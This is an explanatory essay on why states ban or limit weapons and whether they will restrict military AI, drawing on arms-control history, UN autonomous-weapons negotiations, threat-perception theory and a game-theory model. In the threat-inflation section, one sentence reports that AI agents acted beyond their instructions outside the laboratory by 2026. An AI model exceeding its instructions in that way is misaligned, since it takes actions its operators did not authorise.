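# Why governments ban or control threatening weapons, and whether they will do so with military AI

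## What it means to restrict a weapon

States have long written rules against particular weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) traces such attempts from Hindu texts more than two thousand years old, which forbid poisoned and barbed arrows, through the popes' condemnation of the crossbow to modern treaties on poison gas, nuclear missiles, land mines and blinding lasers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a candidate for restriction too. Armed forces use it to gather intelligence and pick out targets, and some weapons can find and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Many people think governments will probably ban or control weaponised AI once they see it as a serious threat, as they have with other frightening weapons.

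The expectation that governments will restrict military AI has a weak form and a strong form. A restriction here is any rule that limits making, owning, selling or using a weapon. In the weak form, at least one government accepts some restriction on military AI. An export rule aimed at a rival would be enough, and so would a promise from a country that has no such weapons and no plans for any. In the strong form, the leading military powers give up something they value.

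Evidence for the weak form is easily mistaken for evidence for the strong one. By 2022, 164 states had joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, but the United States, Russia and China had not. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who says it is hard to call a ban a success if the states that make or use the weapon stay outside it, however many others ratify it.

### Kinds of restriction

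A weapon moves from research to production, then into stockpiles and military units, and sometimes into use. Governments have set rules at each stage, and a rule at one stage usually leaves some activity at another unrestricted.

| What the rule limits | Example | What states may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the technology | Missile Technology Control Regime (1987): members limit exports of missile technology | Build and keep their own missiles |
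| Development or possession | Mine Ban Treaty (1997): members may not make, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines | Keep anti-vehicle mines |
| Numbers | Washington Naval Treaty (1922): members capped the size and number of their warships | Keep a fleet below the cap |
| Use | Hague Declaration (1899): armies may not fire expanding bullets in war | Issue the same bullets to police |

Governments give up far more under some kinds of restriction than others. Members of the missile regime lose some export sales but keep their missiles. Scharre and Lamberth call such arrangements "security cartels", because the members hold a military advantage and agree to preserve it. Denial means keeping a technology from others while retaining it oneself. It is a restriction, but weak evidence that anyone will accept limits on their own forces. Arms control, in the narrower sense, is restraint that rival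 states accept together. Scharre and Lamberth use the term for both, which is common but obscures who is giving something up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has elements of both. Its five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members renounce nuclear weapons and get access to civilian nuclear power.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, by Project Ploughshares, also counts confidence-building measures, such as notifications and exchanges of information, as arms control. These measures can make a war caused by misunderstanding less likely. But a hotline doesn't limit any weapon, and neither would an agreement merely to keep talking about military AI, so such an agreement would not make even the weak form of the claim true.

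### Treaties, pledges, tacit restraint and national rules

Restrictions also differ in legal form. A treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, binds the states that ratify it. In a voluntary pledge, governments state what they will do without taking on a legal duty. Members of the Australia Group have done this since 1985 for exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Tacit restraint involves no formal agreement. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from deploying neutron bombs in this way during the Cold War.

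A national rule is one government's decision about its own territory or forces. Japan is the most striking case in the survey. In 1607 the Tokugawa shogunate ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, where it approved almost no orders except its own, and two years later it began paying them salaries whether or not they made guns. Firearms nearly disappeared from Japanese arsenals for some 250 years, although no law prohibited them. No rival power had agreed to these restrictions, and the government that replaced the shogunate in the 1860s rearmed quickly.

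Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a restriction's legal status makes little difference to whether states observe it. States have broken binding treaties, particularly in wartime, and have kept some informal understandings. On their account, governments hold back mostly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind. A written agreement still helps, because each side then knows what the other will treat as a violation.

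The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The summary table in their 2022 paper lists six entries based on non-binding arrangements or tacit cooperation, and rates all six as at least partly successful. But tacit restraint that never took hold leaves very little record, so failures of this kind were unlikely to be included in the table.

### What a rule on AI weapons would have to name

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats have spent years on a more exact definition. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, applies the term to a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to do any of the three. A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand,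 or if its operators use it only to destroy objects. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) notes that many military drones fall outside the definition because a remote operator makes the decisions, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

AI targeting support is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which the Israeli army has used to identify suspected targets in Gaza. The Romanian outlet Prompt Media, in *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), warns against confusing such software with autonomous weapons. It also reports a concern that operators may come to approve the software's suggestions automatically. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not cover targeting support, even where the human check had become a formality.

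An advanced AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of present ability, which can serve civilian or hostile ends. Because it is not in itself a weapon, it is much harder to define in a rule than a gas or a bullet. Soldiers on both sides of a front know what "no gas" means. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. It would have been unclear whether such a pledge covered civilian railways that could carry troops, or factories that could switch to making weapons. Similarly, AI software that predicts when a vehicle will need repair is not a weapon, but it can help an army keep more vehicles ready to fight. Civilian use also spreads the technology widely, so many more governments and companies would have to follow a rule for it to work.

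The comparison is also encouraging, because states did restrict particular products of industry and could easily define a submarine. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the rules on submarines and aircraft failed because of how those weapons came to be used in combat. They also argue that states could restrict specific military uses of AI without defining AI as a whole.

Even a single use is hard to define, though. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a 2025 argument over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". The chair's draft had covered systems that select and engage targets, but by December it covered systems that identify, select and engage them. On a plain reading, the added verb narrows the definition, because a system must now do all three to be covered.

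Another dispute was about whether to define a weapon by its purpose. The international ban on blinding lasers covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power or other technical features. Lamberth and Scharre regard this as a way to avoid predicting how a technology will develop. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the group of experts on autonomous weapons explains that its definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group considered wording based on design purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. A government cannot escape a capability test just by declaring an innocent purpose. But the test also covers weapons with an autonomous mode that their owners seldom use, which probably gives those owners one more reason to resist binding rules. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*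 (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments not to narrow the definition, because all the later provisions depend on it.

### How the CCW and the General Assembly work

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention itself is a framework, and separate protocols set the limits on particular weapons. The five protocols so far cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect, among other things, but there is none on autonomous weapons.

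The parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a proposal. Something like this happened at the review conference of November 2026. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), while Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

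The need for consensus also shapes a text well before the final decision. At a preparatory meeting that the United Nations transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been lost and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. And a government can join a consensus without committing itself to much. Turkey said in a single statement that it was ready to accept the experts' report and that the group's work should never become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

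Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), accuses some states of using the consensus rule to block progress. The case for the rule is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. Russia, China and the United Kingdom all spoke at the preparatory meeting in favour of continuing within the CCW. Consensus makes a demanding rule unlikely, but any that passed would have the assent of the states whose weapons matter most, which a treaty negotiated elsewhere among willing countries might lack.

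Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, a majority can pass a resolution, and no government has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft before the full Assembly does. A disarmament resolution is a recommendation, so even the governments that vote for it have no duty to give up a weapon, whereas a treaty binds those that ratify it.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Its central request, quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), is that the parties to the CCW work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". This left the matter to a body where any single party can block a decision. In October 2026, 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument in a First Committee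 resolution, but the CCW's review conference ended the following month without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A large majority can also exclude the governments that matter most. The Arms Control Association reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the committee passed two other drafts, one on military AI in general by 166 to 5 and one on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both.

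### What counts as success

A restriction succeeds when it changes what states do. Scharre and Lamberth apply this standard to every case in their survey. They look for restraint in what states develop, how much they build, where they deploy it or how they use it, and they count an agreement that produces no restraint as a failure. Signatures are a bad substitute for this test because a state can comply with the wording of an agreement and still use the weapon. The 1899 declaration covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany was technically within the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in the First World War. States can also change their behaviour without signing a treaty. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but in 2014 it pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

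Counting a treaty's signatories is easier than judging whether it changed their behaviour. A government may renounce a weapon it never intended to use, in which case the treaty has changed nothing. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that this was true of many countries that joined the mine ban after the Cold War. The strong form of the claim is therefore confirmed only if a leading power forgoes an AI weapon that it would otherwise have built or used, and outsiders can rarely be sure of that.

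Almost every restriction has had violators, so judging whether a weapon is restricted also means deciding how many violators are too many. In their summary table, Scharre and Lamberth rate the bans on land mines and cluster munitions as both "generally successful, with some exceptions". In their discussion, however, they describe the resulting restraint as "mixed" and the cluster munitions ban as the less successful of the two, and they note that Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have all continued to use cluster munitions.

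## How a technology comes to be seen as a threat

Governments seldom restrict a weapon unless someone fears it. That fear begins with threat perception, a judgement that someone or something has both the ability and the intention, or at least the tendency, to do serious harm. The political scientist J. David Singer put this judgement into a formula in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958):

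perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer multiplied the two estimates, so the threat is zero if either estimate is zero. An enemy without weapons poses no threat, and neither does a heavily armed friend. The political scientist Robert Jervis notes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other bought more arms.

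Suppose a government is watching a neighbour's drone force. Its analysts agree from satellite photographs that the neighbour's capability is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but photographs can't show intent. One analyst thinks the drones are for defence and puts hostile intent at 0.1, while a colleague puts it at 0.6. Multiplying capability by intent gives a perceived threat of 0.04 for the first analyst and 0.24 for the second. Then the neighbour doubles its force, and capability rises to 0.8. If the first analyst keeps intent at 0.1, the threat doubles to 0.08. But she may decide that a peaceful neighbour would not have bought so many drones and raise intent to 0.3, which makes the threat 0.24, six times her original estimate.

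These numbers are made up, and no defence ministry can measure hostile intent this precisely. The formula is mainly useful for finding out what two analysts disagree about.

Intent is usually harder to estimate than capability for tanks or missiles, but the capability of AI weapons is also hard to estimate because so much of it lies in software. A UN report described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone hunting down soldiers in Libya in March 2020, possibly without human control. A photograph of the drone would not show whether it was operating autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn writes in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* that Turkey denies using the drone without human control but seems to accept that it can work autonomously.

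The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also mistrusted each other before they began competing over military AI. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo cites Gary Locke, the US ambassador to China from 2011 to 2014, who spoke of a "question mark" over China's intentions. Chinese officials described US policy as a ploy to frustrate their country's growth. This existing suspicion therefore affects how each government judges the other's AI weapons.

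### The security dilemma

Two governments can frighten each other even if both want peace. Jervis explains this through the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states rarely have such options. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that strong could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but says the British often overlooked their own navy's ability to threaten German trade and colonies.

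The dilemma is worse when officials don't realise they are in it. A government that knows its own aims are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too. If the rival objects to the government's weapons, officials conclude that it must be planning an attack. At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". In Singer's terms, Acheson was ready to treat a Soviet complaint as evidence of hostile intent.

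A rival can also come to seem less hostile while its capability grows. Jervis cites a survey from the 1970s in which 36 per cent of US military officers thought the Soviet Union's motives were primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been arguing about whether it wanted to conquer the world or only to expand. The Soviet nuclear arsenal had grown enormously in the meantime.

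A government that knows about the dilemma can still misjudge its rival. British leaders in the 1930s were wary of provoking Germany needlessly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, and they treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted to keep the existing order, but that it helped to destroy Europe because Hitler didn't want to keep it.

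How threatened a government feels also depends on how much harm it would suffer if it misjudged another country's intentions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to much smaller disturbances. Fast autonomous weapons may put more countries in Austria's position. Kallenborn notes that a person typically needs 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, while one German defence system can respond to an incoming rocket-propelled grenade in less than one millisecond.

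An early mathematical model describes what happens when each side arms in response to the other. As Fearon explains, Lewis Richardson assumed in 1919 that states build weapons at a rate set by the threat they perceive. In the model's usual form, the first state's arms (x) change over time according to

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here y is the rival's stock of arms, k is how strongly the first state reacts to it, a is the first state's population's resistance to paying for more arms, and g is a standing grievance. The rival has a matching equation, with l for its reaction and b for its population's resistance. The arms race levels off if ab is larger than kl, but if kl is larger, even a small build-up can grow without limit. As Fearon points out, though, the states in this model react automatically, so neither can respond to the other's build-up by proposing a treaty.

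### Which hazards people want regulated

Singer and Jervis mainly studied how governments judge each other. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied how people judge hazards such as nuclear power, and summarised the results in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one survey, he and his colleagues asked experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a service club to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including how familiar the risk was and whether people took it voluntarily. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all the undesirable characteristics.

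The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding characteristics whose ratings rise and fall together. Two factors explained much of the pattern. A hazard scores high on dread if people think it uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in who bears the risk. It scores high on the unknown factor if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Dread mattered more for policy, since the more people dreaded a hazard, the more risk they saw in it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk depended more on how many people a hazard killed each year.

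An autonomous weapon is lethal, new and hard to control, so most people would probably put it high on both factors, but they would not necessarily demand a ban. Unlike regulating its own power stations more strictly, giving up a weapon might put a country at a military disadvantage. People may also dread something when a researcher asks about it but hardly think of it otherwise. Few technologies could be more dreadful than nuclear weapons, but the FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) found that they ranked exceptionally low among Americans' concerns.

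Anger can counteract the effects of fear. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) cites a nationally representative US study in which fear raised people's estimates of the risk of terrorism and anger lowered them. An attack by a known enemy may well make people both angry and afraid, so it won't necessarily make them more cautious about weapons.

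### Who declares a threat

Public dread does not become policy by itself. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern by looking at psychology and culture as well as the hazards themselves. Securitisation theory focuses on one part of this process, the moment when someone in authority declares an emergency.

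Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they regard naming a security threat as a speech act, a statement that changes a situation by being made, as "I do" does at a wedding. The speaker, usually a minister or another member of the elite, declares that something faces an urgent threat to its survival. This is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity or the climate. The audience may be the public, or other politicians and military leaders. Only if it accepts the claim can the government take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as going to war or suspending civil rights. If the audience does not accept it, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

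Declaring an emergency matters because the death toll alone doesn't determine what counts as one. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks, but governments accept the accidents as part of life and have used terrorism to justify surveillance and war. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argues that the power to declare an emergency belongs above all to the state and its elites, that they can easily use it for their own purposes, and that this is hard to prevent.

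The theory leaves open whether a government that declares a weapon a threat will restrict it or build more. Wæver observes that the word "security" still brings to mind a threat and a state-led defence against it. When the threat is a weapon, the obvious defence is often a weapon of one's own. Supporters of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb argued this way: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The historian Alex Wellerstein finds that almost everyone who comments on nuclear weapons is afraid of them, but opponents want to end the possibility of further horrors, while supporters hope to use the fear to deter enemies.

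The response to a threat depends largely on whom the speaker wants to protect. Sears (2020) argues that treating human-made threats to humanity's survival as matters of national security could make them worse, and proposes that policy should protect humankind as a whole. A president who warns that a rival's AI endangers the nation can respond by getting ahead of the rival, but this doesn't help a campaigner who thinks AI weapons endanger everyone. Campaigners cannot order exceptional measures, so they have to persuade the governments that can.

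Scholars also disagree about whether a threat counts as securitised if no exceptional measures follow, as Floyd explains in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*. If such measures are required, the theory fits a sudden build-up or an emergency export ban better than it fits most arms control, because governments usually negotiate and ratify treaties through ordinary procedures. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in this ordinary way since 2014.

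### Four fears and the restrictions they favour

People who agree that a weapon is threatening may fear different things about it. The table matches four common fears with the restrictions that people who hold them tend to favour. These tendencies are inferred from past cases and current proposals, and most governments have more than one of these fears at once.

| What people fear | Restriction they tend to favour | Example |
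|---|---|---|
| A rival will gain an advantage | Denial, or equal limits for both sides | Missile Technology Control Regime; Washington Naval Treaty |
| The weapon will harm civilians, or harm soldiers cruelly | A ban on possession or use | Mine Ban Treaty |
| Rulers will lose political control at home | National rules on who may make or own the weapon | Tokugawa controls on gunsmiths |
| The weapon will cause accidents or exceed its orders | Limits on operation, with testing and human control | Proposed limits on an autonomous weapon's targets |

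A government that fears a rival's advantage would like only the rival to give up the weapon. Denying the rival the weapon comes closest to that. An equal limit is a compromise, and it leaves the government exposed if the rival cheats. According to Kallenborn, arms control debates set the fear of a rival's advantage against the fear of what horrific weapons will do as they spread. Opponents of a treaty worry that their country will obey it while its adversaries build the weapon.

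Concern for civilians leads more directly to a ban, but the ban need not cover every version of the weapon. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Kallenborn suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise cover only those that use machine learning to attack people, because software has trouble telling farmers from soldiers. He would put turrets that defend ships against missiles in the lowest risk category. Such a limited treaty could let armed forces keep the weapons they most fear losing.

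Many in the armed forces deny that autonomous weapons are more dangerous to civilians. They argue that people make mistakes when they are tired or frustrated, and that software could aim more accurately. The Brookings article cites an AI-assisted machine gun that Israel reportedly used to kill an Iranian nuclear scientist without hitting his wife, who was inches away. One assassination is weak evidence of error rates across a war. Still, someone who sincerely wants to protect civilians could accept the argument about accuracy and favour the weapons, so even fear for civilians does not always lead to restriction.

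Rulers who fear losing control at home want to keep weapons from their own subjects. The Tokugawa shogunate's control of gunsmiths probably stemmed partly from this fear. This fear can also extend to events abroad. The Austrian statesman Metternich worried that revolutions in other countries would encourage groups in Austria to overturn the existing order, and he claimed a right to supervise the politics of the Italian states. Citizens may have more to fear from autonomous weapons than their rulers do. Kallenborn warns that a government could fit a swarm of drones with facial recognition and send it to kill opponents of the regime. Such a government would want to keep the weapon for itself and deny it to its opponents.

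Fear of accidents tends to produce rules about how a weapon operates. Rivals can share this fear, since an accidental war would hurt them both. Machine-learning systems can misidentify a target because of fog, tree branches or an unexpected colour. A text that the CCW's expert group discussed in July 2024 would have limited which types of targets an autonomous weapon could attack and how many attacks it could carry out. It also called for human control and operator training, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

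Human forces exceed their orders too. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis recalls that the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thinks this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue, but he doubts accidents often turn out so well.

### How officials and experts have described military AI

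Several of these fears had entered the debate on military AI before 2025. Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote of an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. They worried that image recognition could make it easier to target groups of civilians, and that software might misread data and cause an army to bomb a civilian building. Yet the United States and China both see autonomous weapons as strategic assets, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's article.

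Governments' positions on autonomous weapons in 2025 and 2026 show a similar division. Concern for civilians could explain why so many states want a treaty, and fear of a rival's advantage could explain why the United States and Russia oppose binding rules. But many of the treaty's supporters, like many members of the mine ban, may have little to give up. The division is therefore consistent with fear influencing governments, but also with governments only looking after their own interests.

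In the UN First Committee, a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command won 51 fewer votes than one on military AI in general. If governments responded to dread as the people in Slovic's surveys did, the nuclear draft should have won more. The comparison is rough because the drafts asked for different things. A likely explanation is that many of the governments that did not support the nuclear draft rely on nuclear weapons, either their own or an ally's. If so, dread did not outweigh what they hoped to gain from the weapons.

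Speeches are weaker evidence than votes because an official who wants a larger budget or stricter export controls may call AI a threat whether or not they believe it. Repeated surveys of the people who make these decisions, like the ones that asked American officers about Soviet motives, would be a better test of what they believe.

### Exaggerated threats and their costs

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence warrants, whether by mistake or on purpose. According to a Cato Institute essay, academic work on how states misjudge danger mostly deals with honest errors, such as psychological bias and faulty intelligence. The essay adds that security organisations naturally defend themselves by pointing to the dangers they confront, and that this easily turns into exaggeration, especially as the threat declines.

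Press coverage exaggerated the abilities of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya. Headlines likened it to the Terminator, a comparison Kallenborn dismissed as nonsense. He pointed out that a sticky note could cause an advanced vision system to misidentify an apple as an iPod. His description of the technology was fair in 2021 but would be a poor guide to AI in 2026, when AI agents have acted beyond their instructions outside the laboratory.

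Exaggeration is hardest to correct when the possible harm is enormous. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "between one in three and even", and that by some estimates a nuclear exchange could have killed more than 200 million people. A one-in-three chance of 200 million deaths means about 67 million expected deaths. If the true chance was one in a thousand, there were 200,000 expected deaths. That difference ought to matter greatly to policy, but Sunstein (2002) cites an experiment which found that changes in probability matter relatively little to people once a risk has stirred their emotions.

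A response to an exaggerated threat can kill people. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that after a terrorist attack, the public will demand a substantial government response even if the risk doesn't warrant one. Extensive airport security may lead some people to drive instead of flying. Because driving is much more dangerous, the precautions could cause more deaths than they prevent.

Jervis argues that when states react too quickly to weapons, the main harm is that the two sides lose what they could have gained by cooperating and face a greater danger of needless arms races and wars. The price of the extra arms matters less. The Singapore Armed Forces' *How threat assessments can become self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) explains that a mistaken assessment can help create the threat it describes. If American analysts overestimated China's autonomous weapons and Washington built enough to match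 the estimate, Chinese analysts would have a real American build-up to worry about.

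## Why fear of a weapon can lead to a ban or to an arms race

A government that fears a weapon often has reason both to ban it and to acquire it, because the features that make a weapon frightening are often the ones that make it useful. People dread flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons because burning fuel can reach soldiers inside trenches and bunkers, and armies want them for the same reason. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, thinks this largely explains why intense campaigns to outlaw them have failed. A protocol to the CCW limits their use where civilians are concentrated, but armies may still use them against enemy soldiers. Watts also suggests that chemical and biological weapons were useful chiefly for terrorising enemy troops. If so, most of their military value came from the fear they caused.

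### Royse's rule

M. W. Royse believed that governments almost always keep the weapons that work. In *Aerial Bombardment* (1928), he examined the international conferences on the rules of war from 1856 to 1922 and concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness" (quoted in Crootof, *The Killer Robots Are Here*, 2015). The delegates at The Hague kept high explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes as legitimate weapons. They condemned expanding and explosive bullets, which Royse considered inefficient, and bombing from free balloons, which he considered useless.

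Royse's explanation is that nobody can force sovereign states to compromise, whereas a state can limit what its citizens do to keep their interests from colliding. Each government therefore accepts only limits that don't weaken its own defences. He thought this was why conferences could agree on the Red Cross rules, which helped every army and put none at a disadvantage. He gave a similarly practical reason for the safety of civilians, writing that London had escaped bombardment before the First World War because no cannon on the Continent could reach it.

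In a recent essay for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco makes the claim more cautiously, writing that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it becomes central to military power.

The rule is hard to test because someone has to judge how effective each weapon was. The British army apparently considered expanding bullets effective. It adopted them in the 1890s because the small bullets from its new rifle often failed to stop an attacker, and Britain's delegate defended them at The Hague, but by 1907 Britain had accepted the ban. Scholars also disagree about poison gas. Crootof says it has proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception to the rule, while Watts says gas never offered enough of an advantage to count as effective. Scharre and Lamberth are closer to Crootof, pointing out that even the threat of gas makes the enemy fight in masks,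 which restrict breathing and make it harder to aim. Much of this disagreement is about how much a weapon must achieve to count as effective.

### Criteria that scholars have added

Later scholars still treated effectiveness as central but added other criteria. Watts lists six criteria for restrictions of any kind, and Crootof lists eight for bans. Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists, asking first whether states want a restriction and then whether it is feasible. Whether states want one depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror, meaning how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising they think it is.

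| Consideration | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Effectiveness; whether other weapons can do the same job | The most important influence on whether states want a restriction |
| Harm | Wounds that army doctors cannot easily treat | Unnecessary suffering; indiscriminate effects | Part of perceived horror |
| Disruption of the existing order | A sign that restriction will fail | Not listed | Part of perceived horror |
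| History of the weapon | Novelty; how widely armies have deployed it | Earlier rules on similar weapons | Earlier rules on similar weapons |
| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern and campaigns | Not a separate criterion |
| Practicality | Not listed | A clear, narrow ban; enough committed states | Clarity; ability to comply; verification; number of states needed |

Watts divides effectiveness into access and dominance. A weapon gives access if it can reach enemies that earlier weapons could not, as submarines and aircraft did, and it gives dominance if it can win battles or whole wars. Crootof adds that a government will give up even an effective weapon more readily if something else can do the same job. Armies could accept the ban on permanently blinding lasers partly because they kept "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. Most of the failed bans in her study covered weapons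 that were both extremely effective and unique.

Horror matters less than expected in these accounts. Crootof includes unnecessary suffering in her list, but doubts that the argument helps much to secure a ban, because campaigners make it about nearly every weapon and governments can disagree in good faith. Watts finds that horror has more influence when a weapon causes wounds that army surgeons are poorly equipped to treat. Surgeons know how to treat ordinary bullet and shrapnel wounds, and few attempts to restrict the weapons that cause them have succeeded. But surgeons rely on X-rays to find fragments, and states readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on them.

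Governments also give up weapons more easily before they have deployed them. They banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used one in combat, although the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development. Campaigns against land mines and cluster munitions, which armies already held in large numbers, began in the late 1960s and early 1970s and took decades to produce bans. But Watts calls the link between deployment and restriction tenuous, partly because governments are unlikely to deploy weapons that obviously violate the laws of war.

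All three lists are better at explaining past cases than at predicting new ones. Crootof derives eight factors from nine kinds of weapon or warfare, and so many factors could be used to explain almost any outcome. She doesn't say how much weight each should have. Watts concedes that politics, culture and even personalities may matter more than the weapon's properties.

### A two-state illustration

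A simple game illustrates how the same fear can favour restraint in one case and an arms race in another. Its numbers are not estimates for any real weapon. Two states each decide whether to arm with a new weapon or abstain, without knowing what the other will choose.

| | State B abstains | State B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State A abstains** | 0 for each | −L for A, V for B |
| **State A arms** | V for A, −L for B | −H for each |

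V is what a state gains by being the only one with the weapon. H is the harm to each state if both have it, including the expense and the greater danger of a terrible war. L is the loss to a state that faces the weapon without having it. V and H are positive, and L is greater than H.

Suppose the states play once, with V = 8, H = 8 and L = 20. If B abstains, A gets 8 by arming and 0 by abstaining. If B arms, A loses 8 by arming too and 20 by abstaining. A is better off arming in both cases, and so is B. Both therefore arm and lose 8, although each would have got 0 if both had abstained. This happens for any values that fit the conditions above, because V is greater than 0 and H is less than L. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

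Rivals usually face each other for years, though, so each can respond to what the other does. Suppose each state abstains as long as the other does, but arms permanently once the other has armed. This threat is credible because a state whose rival has armed would rather lose H than L. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. A patient government that expects the rivalry to last has a high δ. If a state cheats, it gains V now and loses H in every later round. Those losses add up to

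δH + δ²H + δ³H + … = δH/(1 − δ)

Abstaining forever is worth 0, so a state has no reason to cheat if V is no larger than δH/(1 − δ). Rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ ≥ V/(V + H)

With H = 8, the threshold for δ is 0.2 if V = 2, 0.5 if V = 8 and about 0.79 if V = 30. A state with a δ of 0.6 would expect future losses worth 12 if it cheated, which is enough to deter it from cheating for a gain of 2 or 8, but not for a gain of 30. If the two states went back to abstaining after two rounds of punishment, the threat would deter less, and the threshold for V = 8 would rise from 0.5 to about 0.62.

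Fear therefore helps restraint when it raises H and hurts it when it raises V. With V = 8, raising H from 8 to 32 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. Fear of accidents or of an uncontrollable war raises H, because both sides would suffer. Fear of what a rival could do with the weapon tends to raise V, because a government can see that it could do the same with the weapon itself. The threshold depends on the ratio of V to H, so it stays the same if both double. A weapon that becomes more terrible and more useful in equal measure is therefore no easier to restrain.

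L doesn't appear in the threshold, but it matters when a state doubts its rival. Suppose δ = 0.6, V = 2, H = 8 and L = 20. If the rival keeps the agreement, a state does better by 10 if it also keeps it, because cheating would gain it 2 but lead to future losses of 12. But if the rival arms regardless, a state that abstains loses 20 in the first round instead of 8. For a state that doesn't know what its rival will do, abstaining is worthwhile only if it puts the chance of betrayal below about 45 per cent. If L were 48, the limit would be 20 per cent. In this way the security dilemma can produce an arms race between two governments that both prefer restraint.

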